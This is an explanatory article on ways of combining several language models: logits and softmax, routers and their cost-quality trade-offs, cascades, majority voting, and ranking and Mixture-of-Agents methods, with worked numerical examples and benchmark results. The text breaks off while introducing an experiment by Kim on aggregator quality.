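# Multi-LLM Collaboration: Routing, Ensembling and Proxy-Tuning, and Their Use in Controlling Model Behaviour

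## How language models generate text and where they can be combined

Multi-LLM collaboration uses two or more large language models (LLMs) to produce a single reply. A developer may send each request to whichever model suits it, merge the finished answers of several models, or combine the models' predictions word by word as they generate the reply. These methods all work at inference time, when a trained model produces a reply, and do not change the models themselves. Weight merging, a related technique, combines several models into one new model before use.

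Combining models lets a developer change how a system behaves without retraining its main model. For example, a small model with careful safety training can answer sensitive requests in place of a larger one, or shift the larger one's choice of words.

### From text to scores and back

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "wasn't" a low one. More precisely, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, while words in other languages are split into more pieces. The 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, becomes 27 tokens. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and models from different developers often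 have different vocabularies, which is an obstacle to adding their predictions together.

At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If s(w) is the logit of token w, then

P(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words, and the first four columns below give their figures. The last column applies the same formula after adding 1 to a single logit.

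| Next word | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability with 1 added to the logit of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all four would change nothing. Adding 1 to just one logit multiplies that word's odds against each of the others by about 2.7, which is enough here to move "the" from second place to first. Several methods for combining models do this kind of addition, using numbers from a second model.

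The system then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so its text is repetitive and the same prompt always produces the same output. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, but there are so many improbable tokens that it picks them often enough to produce strange sentences. The usual compromise is to divide every logit by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and favours the leading tokens, as the fourth column shows, while a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.

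After picking a token, the system appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Each choice therefore becomes part of the input for all later choices. The text so far does not all have to come from one model, so a second model can take over in the middle of a sentence and continue from there.

### Base models and tuned models

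A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (weights plus a smaller set of similar numbers), on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern model into four stages. The first, pretraining, teaches the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

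The later stages turn the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they train it on pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, so that it favours the chosen one. In the textbook's example, the request is for ways to embezzle money. The chosen response declines, and the rejected one starts describing fake expense reports. Finally, developers train the model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. All such further training, which changes a model's weights to alter its skills or behaviour, is called fine-tuning.

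The effect on behaviour can be large. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta, on ToxiGen, a test that presents hateful statements which the model should not continue. The base model with 13 billion parameters produced toxic text 70.4% of the time, while the chat version of the same size produced none.

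Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, but it takes more computing power for larger models and ordinarily requires access to the weights, which many developers do not release.

### What a developer can get at

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, read every logit and train it further. The maker of a closed-weight model lets others use it only through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), a way for one program to send requests to another. At a minimum, customers can send text and receive text.

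Some APIs offer a little more. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a developer can set the temperature, request the log probabilities of the output tokens, and add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. A bias of −100 should in effect ban a token, and 100 should force it. Support for these options varies by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models.

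A log probability is the logarithm of the softmax output. At any given step, it differs from the logit by the same constant for every token, so a full list of log probabilities would work as well as the logits for combining predictions. But customers get only a small part of that list. According to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide since archived, developers could request log probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 under that restriction, though they call it an extremely limited setting.

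### Four levels of collaboration

The most widely applicable classification of the methods is based on these differences in access. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into four levels, according to the access they need and the kind of information that passes between the models. It is a position paper, so it argues for a research direction and reports no new experiments. Many of the same researchers also built a software library that runs the methods side by side, and *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 methods under the same four levels.

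At the **API level**, the system chooses which model writes the response. The standard example is a router, which makes this choice after reading the request. To train one, the developer runs every model on a set of practice questions, records which did best on each, and fine-tunes a small language model to predict which model will do best. The answering models can stay closed because the router needs only their replies.

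At the **text level**, models take each other's output as input. In multi-agent debate, each model first answers the question independently, then receives the other answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, one model summarises the result. This too works with closed models.

Methods at the **logit level** combine models during generation. Liu and colleagues' proxy-tuning runs a large base model alongside two copies of a small one, only one of which is fine-tuned. At every step, the system subtracts the untuned copy's logits from the tuned copy's and adds the difference to the large model's logits. This requires access to the large model's logits but not its weights, and all the models must share a vocabulary so that each logit refers to the same token in every model.

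Combining models at the **weight level** merges them into a single model. One method, the greedy soup, ranks the candidates by their scores on practice questions and starts with the best. It then averages in the weights of the others one at a time, keeping each addition only if the score improves. The developer needs all the models' weights, and the models usually have to share an architecture (the same internal layout) so that each weight has a counterpart to be averaged with.

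Some methods can be classified at more than one level. In Co-LLM, a small trained component decides, token by token, when to switch from one model to another. The position paper classifies Co-LLM as logit-level because the collaboration happens during decoding, while *MoCo* classifies it as API-level, along with the routers, because the component selects a model.

Feng and colleagues also rank the levels by the resources they generally use at inference time, with text using the most, followed by logit, API and weight. Text-level methods use the most because several models generate text and wait for each other's output, which adds delay and memory use. Weight-level methods use the least because only one model is left to run. *MoCo* gives formulas for a rough estimate, counting two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a single model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 billion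 operations per token. The table applies these formulas to a pool of three such models.

| Level | Example | Access needed | Cost rank | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Two-round debate | Replies only | 1 (dearest) | 84 billion |
| Logit | Averaging the predictions of all three | Logits or probabilities, shared vocabulary | 2 | 42 billion |
| API | Router with 1 billion parameters | Replies only | 3 | 16 billion |
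| Weight | Greedy soup | All weights, usually one architecture | 4 | 14 billion |

The ranking is a rule of thumb. Majority voting over one answer from each of the three models is a text-level method, but the same formulas give 42 billion operations for it, no more than for averaging their predictions. The figures also leave out training. The router and the soup both require some form of it, since someone has to run all the candidates on the practice questions first.

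### The argument for several models and the argument for one

Feng and colleagues argue for combining models on the grounds that any single model underrepresents the world's data, skills and people. On data, they point out that knowledge goes out of date and that developers have to leave private and copyrighted material out of training. The owner of such material could train a local model on it and use that model alongside a general-purpose one. On skills, they argue that no one model handles every kind of task well, and that further training in one skill can damage others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The paper's leaderboard figures date from November 2024, so they are weak evidence of how today's strongest models compare.

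The argument about people concerns values as much as knowledge. A single team usually decides how to train and align a model, and research has documented cultural, political and social biases in the resulting models. Jurafsky and Martin trace some of this bias to the training text, a disproportionate share of which was written by people from the United States and other developed countries, so what the models generate tilts towards their perspectives. Feng and colleagues doubt that more varied data would solve the problem, since models trained on very diverse web text still reproduce its majority views. They would rather have different communities contribute their own models.

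An appendix to the paper addresses two opposing views. One is that developers can close the gaps by improving a single model, either with fine-tuning that takes little compute or with retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and places them in the prompt. The paper argues that fine-tuning risks the forgetting just described, and that a model may not make full use of the documents it receives. It accepts that a future single model could conceivably represent everything perfectly, and claims only that collaboration is a more concrete route, and a more efficient one because it reuses existing work. This defence is fairly modest, and it weakens as the best single model improves.

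Combining models also does not guarantee that one will supply what another lacks, because models trained on much the same web text may share the same gaps. In the *MoCo* experiments, Feng and colleagues found that a trained router worked better with specialised models than with general-purpose ones. They suspect that the general-purpose models' answers were too similar for the choice of model to matter. Collaboration still beat the best single model in 61.0% of their settings, though not in the rest.

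The other opposing view accepts the need for collaboration but holds that it should happen inside one model. Communities could pool their data, engineering teams could each train a part, and users with different values could jointly supply the preferences for alignment. Feng and colleagues consider all of this possible. They answer that people already routinely share finished models, 2,134,229 of which were on the hosting site Hugging Face in October 2025, and that the companies able to run such a joint project have commercial reasons to keep their development closed. They also admit that industry has so far made limited use of collaboration between models. One reason they suggest is that many of the methods need an extra trained component, such as a router, whereas most open-source developers share only model weights.

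## Choosing one model for each request

Developers mainly use routers to save money, because prices vary widely between models. *AgentRouter* (2026) lists February 2026 prices of $15 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and $0.18 for Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. If the small model would have answered a request correctly, sending the request to the large one costs about 80 times as much for no benefit. But before either model has answered, it is hard to know whether the small one will be correct.

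### How a router chooses

The core of a router is a predictor, which the developer trains on the models' scored answers to practice requests. It estimates how well each model will answer a new request. The router also needs an estimate of cost. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, suggest counting the tokens in the request, assuming a reply of the model's average length, and applying the price per token. At inference time, the router picks the model with the highest value of

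q − λc,

where q is the model's predicted quality on this request, c is its predicted cost, and λ (lambda) is a price weight set by the operator. At λ = 0 the router ignores cost. As λ rises, a dearer model needs a larger predicted advantage to win.

Dekoninck and colleagues proved that this rule gives the highest expected quality for any average budget, as long as the estimates are right. When two models tie, the router picks between them at random, with odds set so that the average cost equals the budget. The operator can change λ without retraining. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) used a single frozen router this way for settings ranging from low-cost to high-quality.

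The predictor can be simple. Most predictors start by converting the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. A nearest-neighbour router finds the practice requests with the closest embeddings and checks which models answered them correctly. Urso, Carlini and colleagues (2026) describe a router called PISA in *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference*. PISA sorts the practice requests into clusters and measures how close a new request is to each cluster. A separate logistic regression for each model then turns those measurements into a probability that the model will answer correctly.

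### What a perfect router could achieve

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 per request and a strong model costs 20. Out of 100 requests, both models answer 66 correctly, only the cheap model answers 4 correctly, only the strong model answers 24 correctly, and neither answers the other 6 correctly. A perfect router always picks the cheapest model that will answer correctly, so it sends the strong model only the 24 requests that the cheap model would get wrong and the strong model would get right. The other 76 go to the cheap model, including the 6 that neither can answer, because paying more for those would still produce a wrong answer. The total cost is 24 × 20 + 76 × 1 = 556, or 5.56 per request.

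| Strategy | Correct answers | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 70% | 1.00 |
| Random 24% of requests to the strong model | 74.8% | 5.56 |
| Strong model alone | 90% | 20.00 |
| Perfect router | 94% | 5.56 |

Random routing costs the same as perfect routing but scores 19 points less, so nearly all the benefit comes from picking the right 24 requests. The models' average scores do not help identify those requests, because a predictor based only on the averages would give the strong model the same advantage of 0.2 on every request. The formula would then send everything to the strong model when λ is below about 0.0105 (0.2 divided by the price difference of 19) and everything to the cheap model when λ is higher.

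No router can exceed the perfect router's 94% with this pool, because a router passes on one model's answer unchanged and at least one model must therefore be right. In the example, the perfect router beats the strong model only on the 4 requests that the cheap model alone answers correctly. Adding a third model would raise the limit only if it could correctly answer some of the remaining 6.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that, for real pools of models, a perfect router would make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model, or match its quality at 85% lower cost. In the example, the figures are 40% and 76%.

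### Learning from votes, graphs and prompts

Early routers differed mainly in where their quality estimates came from. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained its routers on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. There were very few votes for any particular pair of models, so *RouteLLM* grouped the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. The routers learned to predict the probability that a strong model's reply would win, and used the strong model only when that probability reached a threshold. Raising the threshold has much the same effect as raising λ.

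Ong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions graded by an LLM, their best router closed half the gap between the two models' scores while sending 13.4% of requests to GPT-4. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) still quotes the resulting 3.66-fold cost saving, at about 95% of GPT-4's score. That saving is relative to random routing, which had to send 49% of requests to GPT-4 to reach the same score, not to using GPT-4 alone. The router scored 8.8 and GPT-4 scored 9.3, which implies that Mixtral alone scored about 8.3, already 89% of GPT-4's score. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, the saving was only 1.49-fold. All these models are now obsolete, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

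A graph router chooses a model by predicting links in a network. In GraphRouter, by Tao Feng, Yanzhen Shen and Jiaxuan You, the nodes are tasks, requests and models, and each link between a request and a model records how well the model did and what it cost. For a new request, the router predicts the links to all the models and picks the best model.

A prompted router needs no training of its own. It prompts a small LLM to grade each request, then sends the request to the model assigned to that grade. LiteLLM, which sells software for calling many models through one system, tested such a router on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents. With GPT-5.4 mini as the grader, the router solved 16 tasks for $14.34. Claude Opus 5 alone also solved 16, for $19.74. This was a vendor's own small test, in which one task changes the score by almost five percentage points.

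The method used to grade requests matters a good deal. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared a router that grades requests by their meaning with one that scores their complexity by fixed rules. Both cut costs by about 58%, but the first gave 82 correct answers out of 90 and the second gave 71. Only the first did significantly better than a control that shuffled the choice of models at equal cost. The same sort of classifier can identify sensitive requests so that they go to a model with stricter safety training.

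### Cascades

A cascade postpones the choice of model until there is an answer to examine. The cheapest model answers first, and a deferral rule passes the request to the next model if the answer looks unreliable. FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published in 2023, applied this to commercial LLM services, using a scorer to judge each answer. *Smart Model Routing* attributes FrugalGPT's savings to the scorer's ability to tell good answers from bad ones, not merely to a lenient standard for accepting them.

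Most deferral rules compare a confidence score with a threshold. The score often comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Some systems instead have the small model check its own answer, or run it several times and measure how much the answers vary. The threshold must be set carefully, because a wrong answer that passes the check goes straight to the user. *RouteNLP* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a system on examples with known answers so that its error rate stays within a chosen limit. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that a deferral rule alone does not check how many wrong answers each stage accepts, or whether that number is within the stage's share of the allowed errors.

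In the example above, a perfect cascade scores the same 94% as the perfect router but costs 5.80 per request, because it runs the cheap model on all 100 requests before passing 24 to the strong model. Passing on only those 24 requires predicting when the strong model will do better. A cascade that can only detect wrong answers passes on 30, including the 6 that the strong model also gets wrong, and costs 7.00 per request. Cascades can also be slower, since a user may have to wait for several models in turn.

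Dekoninck and colleagues show that thresholds have this weakness in general, because a threshold depends only on the current answer. Their alternative makes a new routing decision at each step. It compares stopping now with running one more model, two more models and so on, and scores each option by q − λc. Here c is the total cost of all the models in the option, and q is the expected quality of their best answer. A cascade can therefore continue past a mediocre second model if the third is likely to succeed.

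They then unify the two approaches in what they call cascade routing. The system may start with any model, and after each answer it may stop or move to any other model. The number of possible combinations doubles with each model added to the pool. To keep the search manageable, the algorithm discards any combination in which one model improves the answer too little to justify its cost, along with all larger combinations that contain that combination.

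The experiments compared the methods by the area under each one's quality-cost curve, where a larger area is better. In SWE-Bench, models try to fix real software bugs, and the researchers assumed that tests could show whether each fix worked.

| Method | SWE-Bench, ten models | Mathematics and coding, Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 40.5 | 58.2 |
| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 38.5 | 47.0 |
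| Improved cascade | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Cascade routing | 54.2 | 58.2 |

It is hard to predict from a bug report which model will fix it, so routing did no better on SWE-Bench than a simple mix of models. Routing worked well in the Qwen test, which combined specialist models for mathematics and coding, and where the estimator was given the benchmark each question came from. Checking the answers afterwards added nothing in that test. On general question answering, where neither kind of estimate was good, cascade routing beat the alternatives by about a point at most. Its advantage therefore depends on a reliable way to predict or check the quality of answers.

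### Routing to several models at once

A router can also send one request to several models in parallel. PISA-E, Urso and colleagues' extension of PISA, estimates the probability that most of the models in a group will be right. For example, if three models each have a 0.7 chance of being right and make their errors independently, the probability that at least two are right is 0.784. PISA-E weighs this probability against the group's total cost to choose the group size for each request. It then returns the reply whose meaning is closest to the others, giving more weight to models with a higher predicted chance of being right.

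Urso and colleagues tested PISA-E on four benchmarks. With a strong preference for low cost, it used an average of 1.3 models per request and scored 70.8%. With cost ignored, it used 6.4 models and scored 75.3%, at more than 21 times the price. A perfect router that picked one model per request would have scored 91.8% for about a quarter of that higher price, so better selection would have helped more than adding models. On one of the benchmarks, RouterBench, choosing a single model gave a better balance of quality and cost than varying the number of models.

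### Why real routers miss the ceiling

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than a perfect router. The top five methods on each benchmark differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and a nearest-neighbour router was among the top two on every benchmark.

The researchers think this happens because routers mostly learn which models are good overall. When few models can answer a request, the correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the pool, but the routers keep choosing the models with the best average scores. These hard requests made up 13% of RouterBench and accounted for 64% of the gap to a perfect router. Lucky guesses by individual models explain only a small part of that gap. When Lu and colleagues took ten answers from each model and counted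 a model as right only if most of them were correct, about 93% of the gap remained on the benchmark where they tried this.

More training did not help much either. Lu and colleagues increased the number of practice requests from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger encoder to produce the embeddings, and fine-tuned the whole router. Together these changes raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average, but left the routers 13.27 points below the ceiling. They suggest that a router may need to see part of an attempted answer, which would make it more like a cascade. This seems plausible given Dekoninck and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench, though it would add to the cost.

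Routers do even worse on unfamiliar requests. When Ong and colleagues trained their routers only on Chatbot Arena votes, the routers did about as well as random routing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and slightly worse than random on GSM8K. Adding about 1,500 labelled questions, less than 2% of the training data, made all of them clearly better than random on MMLU. PISA-E, a newer system, scored 16.5 points below a perfect single-model router on familiar kinds of task and about 24 points below on kinds absent from its training.

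Adding a new model to the pool also causes a problem, because a router such as PISA has a separate predictor for each model. A developer has to run the new model on the practice requests before the router can use it. Ong and colleagues' routers partly avoided this, since they also worked without retraining on two new pairs of models: Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Sonnet, and the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They had apparently learned which requests are hard regardless of the model. To use them with a new pair, the operator must already know which of the two models is stronger.

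### Conversations and agent sessions

Most routers judge each message on its own, but the meaning of a message often depends on the conversation before it. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, give the example of a user who discusses COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?" A router that sees only the last message will miss the connection to illness. Giving it the whole conversation can also mislead it, since a long block of code from an earlier reply may outweigh a short, unrelated new question. Their router learns how much of the history to use for each message.

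A long conversation can also change which model is cheaper. A provider can store a model's processing of earlier text, which is called caching, and charge less when the same model reads that text again. Xue and colleagues cite prices for Claude Sonnet of $3.00 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. If Sonnet has a 10,000-token conversation in its cache, rereading it costs $0.003. Reading it with a model that has a list price of $1.00 per million tokens but no cache of the conversation would cost $0.010, more than three times as much. Xue and colleagues' router includes the cache in its cost estimates and the conversation history in its quality estimates, which let it match the strongest model's quality for up to 20.3% less than the best competing router.

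A system can keep the cache useful by choosing a model at the first message and staying with it. *Switchcraft* (2026), which covers agents that call software tools, found that this cost 19.2% less than choosing again at every turn but lowered the accuracy of answers by 5.74 percentage points.

In agent sessions, where a model carries out a long task step by step, a mistake can also affect every later step. *Agentic Routing* (2026) notes that a step that looks cheap can add costs later, when another model has to repair the damage. According to *TACIT-Switch* (2026), switching to the larger model immediately gives up the saving, but switching late may leave little chance of recovery.

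*AgentRouter* compared several methods on 2,400 agent runs of 4 to 12 steps each. The pool contained GPT-4o and three cheaper models, all now well behind the best models. DAAO and Budget-Aware Routing are two other published methods.

| Method | Tasks completed, relative to GPT-4o alone | Cost saved | Added delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, applied at each step | 94.2% | 31.4% | 3 ms |
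| Budget-Aware Routing | 95.6% | 52.7% | 8 ms |
| FrugalGPT cascade | 96.8% | 44.1% | 48 ms |
| AgentRouter | 97.3% | 71.8% | 4.7 ms |
| DAAO | 98.1% | 36.2% | 22 ms |

All five methods saved money, but none completed as many tasks as GPT-4o alone. The cascade did better than RouteLLM on both quality and cost, but was slower.

### Commercial routers and current results

Companies now sell routing as a product. Fortune (2026) reported in August that many startups had entered the market and that companies claimed savings of up to 30% on inference. One of the startups, OpenRouter, gives customers access to hundreds of models through a single service. It was reportedly in talks to be bought by the payments company Stripe at a valuation of up to $10 billion. Another startup, Not Diamond, automatically picks the model for each request.

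The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced its Auto Router on 30 September 2026 in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the product is in public beta and uses a classifier to score each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Whether this is good value depends partly on how well a single mid-priced model would do for the same money.

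InfoQ also reports that practitioners have questioned whether the score for stakes stays reliable over a long agent session. An agent might begin by listing some files and later ask for permission to delete them. The user's reply, "yes, go ahead", looks trivial on its own, but a mistake at that point could be serious. TrueFoundry, another vendor, partly addresses this problem. Its classifier sorts requests into simple, medium and complex tiers, and never moves a conversation back down to a lower tier. This is safer, but one hard question early on can keep an otherwise easy conversation on an expensive model.

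Recent academic results suggest that savings are smaller for operators who will not give up any quality. The router in *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) reached its highest score on RouterBench at about 86% of the cost of the best single model, while its strongest competitor scored slightly lower at about 93%. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) measured quality and cost together on four benchmarks and found only small gains over the best single model, the largest of them on Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. It used model size as a stand-in for price, so the gains at real prices could differ.

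*LLMRouter* (2026) reports more favourable results. In its tests, always using the largest model cost the most and performed only moderately well, because smaller models solved many of the requests that it failed. But no router was best at every price weight. On general language tasks, RouterDC came first when only quality counted and tenth out of eleven when cost mattered most. Operators therefore have to compare routers at the price weight they intend to use.

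Routing tends to be used alongside other cost-saving measures. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) credits caching and routing together for lowering the cost of the company's AI code reviewer, so the savings can't be attributed to routing alone.

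## Combining complete answers from several models

A router returns only one model's answer and loses whatever the others could have contributed. Other methods put the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and combine the finished answers. Each extra answer adds to the cost, but most of these methods, like routers, work with closed models.

### Majority voting

In a majority vote, the system sends the question to N models and returns the answer that most of them gave, which takes N model calls. The votes can also come from one model, as in self-consistency, which samples several solutions to a problem and keeps the most common final answer.

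*Minority Sentinel* (2026) traces the theory of voting to the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, if voters are equally accurate, are right more often than wrong, and make their errors independently, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them. In the earlier example of three models that are each right 70% of the time, the 78.4% chance of a correct majority is the sum of 0.7³ = 0.343, the chance that all three are right, and 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, the chance that exactly two are. With five such models, the chance of a correct majority rises to 83.7%. The effect reverses when each model is right less than 50% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, a vote among three models that are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time.

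Real models share many of their errors, which reduces the gain from voting. Suppose the three 70% models give the same answer on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest. On the first group the vote is only as accurate as a single model, so its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.784 = 73.4%. The gain falls from 8.4 points to 3.4.

Voting can also do harm when one model is much better than the others. Suppose three independent models are right 80%, 60% and 60% of the time. When the best model is right, the vote succeeds if at least one of the others agrees, which has a probability of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. When the best model is wrong, both of the others must be right, which has a probability of 0.36. The total is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 74.4%, so the vote is 5.6 points worse than the best model alone. Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi (2026), in *From Talking Words to Sharing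 Thoughts*, call this anchor corruption. They proved that two equally accurate helpers lower the result if their accuracy w is below

(p − √(p(1 − p))) / (2p − 1),

where p is the accuracy of the best model. For p = 0.8 the threshold is 66.7%, and for p = 0.9 it is 75%. The formula assumes that a correct answer needs two votes. If the weaker models choose different wrong answers and the system gives ties to the best model, the loss is smaller.

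When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without an outright majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough group of identical, independent voters almost always chooses the correct answer if each voter is more likely to pick it than any other answer, even if that probability is well below half. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, their main bound applies only to groups of more than 100 voters, though they also give a result for small groups. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

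### Why open-ended answers need another method

Counting votes requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but two good summaries of an article will almost never match word for word, so each would get one vote. Choi and colleagues therefore had no majority-vote baseline when they tested summaries of news articles. In *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning*, Tekin and Liu (2026) also say the drawback of voting is that equality between differing answers is poorly defined.

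Even short answers can be hard to match. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) used an LLM to judge whether free-form answers matched the correct ones. Human raters agreed with the LLM in only 50 of 60 cases, and most of the answers it wrongly rejected were paraphrases or alternative names.

One way around the problem is to pick the answer most similar to the others, as PISA-E does. But similarity is a crude test, because two sets of medical instructions can be nearly identical except for the dose. A long answer can also be right in one part and wrong in another, so it may be possible to improve on every candidate. These limitations are the main reason for using another model to compare or rewrite the answers.

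### Ranking and fusing

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) combines open-ended replies in two steps. First, 11 models each reply to the request, and a ranking model with 400 million parameters compares the replies in pairs and estimates which is better. The method uses pairs because the differences between good replies are often too subtle to show up when a model scores each one separately. A full ranking takes 110 comparisons because the ranker reads each pair in both orders. In the second step, a model with 3 billion parameters receives the request and the three top-ranked replies, and writes a new reply.

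ChatGPT ranked the results on 5,000 test requests by comparing them in pairs. The best single model, Open Assistant, had an average rank of 3.90, where 1 is best. Returning the ranker's top choice unchanged gave 3.20, and fusing its top three gave 3.01, so most of the improvement came from the ranking. A ranker adds much less when one model nearly always wins, but no model dominated this pool. Vicuna came first most often, on only 21% of requests.

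### Mixture-of-Agents

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) left out the ranker and repeated the rewriting. In its standard set-up, six open-weight models answer the request. Each then receives all six answers, with a prompt to synthesise them into one and a warning that some may be biased or incorrect. A final model, the aggregator, merges the second set of answers into the reply. This takes 13 calls (6 + 6 + 1), though Mehrabi and colleagues count 19, which would fit three rounds of six and a separate aggregator. The method needs no training, but the user sees nothing until the aggregator starts writing.

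Wang and colleagues tested Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge based on GPT-4 to compare each reply with one from GPT-4 and corrects for length. MoA had a win rate of 65.1%, compared with 51.3% for the best of its six member models and 57.5% for GPT-4o. The aggregator did much better when it wrote a new reply than when it chose one of the six.

### Different models or one strong model?

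Wang and colleagues attributed part of this success to the variety of models. They compared six answers from six different models with six answers from a single model, using the same aggregator and two layers for each. The mixed group won 61.3% of the time and the single model 56.7%.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, suspected that the single model had been a weak choice. They repeated the test with the same aggregator and six samples from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the best of the six models. This version, which they call Self-MoA, won 65.7% of the time, against 59.1% for the mixed group. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues tested the models as sources of answers for the aggregator, WizardLM scored 63.8%, higher than the mixture.

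Li and colleagues then tried a case that should favour mixing, using three small models, one specialised in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. They tested 13 mixtures of six answers each, with the general model as the aggregator. The benchmarks were MMLU, CRUX (reasoning about code) and MATH (competition problems).

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the task, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
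| Best of the 13 mixtures for the task | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the best model for the task | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

On code and mathematics, no mixture did as well as a single answer from the right specialist. Merging six answers from the mathematics model also lowered its score, probably because the aggregator was much weaker at mathematics and spoiled some good answers. When the mathematics model merged its own answers, the score rose to 69.8%.

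These comparisons assume that the developer knows which task each question belongs to. When Li and colleagues pooled the three benchmarks and used one group throughout, the best mixture practically tied with six answers from the best all-round model, averaging 60.0% against 59.7%. They also used about 70 groups for each benchmark to measure how the result depended on the average accuracy of the answers and on their variety. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy added 2.6 to 4.7 points, while the same increase in variety added 1.4 to 2.8.

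*MOOSE-Chem2* (2025) found a similar pattern in a system that uses a committee of models to judge whether a scientific hypothesis has improved. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini did better than a committee of three different models, which did better than three copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

*Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) states the general argument for mixing models, which is that repeated sampling makes a single model more reliable but cannot draw on the strengths of others. Some of Li and colleagues' own results support this. After merging 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, they added answers from a second model. Adding Llama 3.1 8B, which was about equally accurate, raised the score by around 2%, but adding a coding model that was 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%.

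Mixing answers from different models can also hedge against not knowing which model to sample. Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on MMLU when used alone, but merging six answers from Qwen scored 69.0% and merging six from Llama scored 71.3%. Merging three from each scored 70.7%.

Kim's experiments use newer models and show how much an aggregator's answers depend on the quality of the candidate answers it receives. The same aggregator answered 200 questions from FRAMES, a question-answering benchmark, with different candidate answers in its prompt. The weaker candidates came from Solar Mini4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Haiku 4.5, and the stronger ones from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5.

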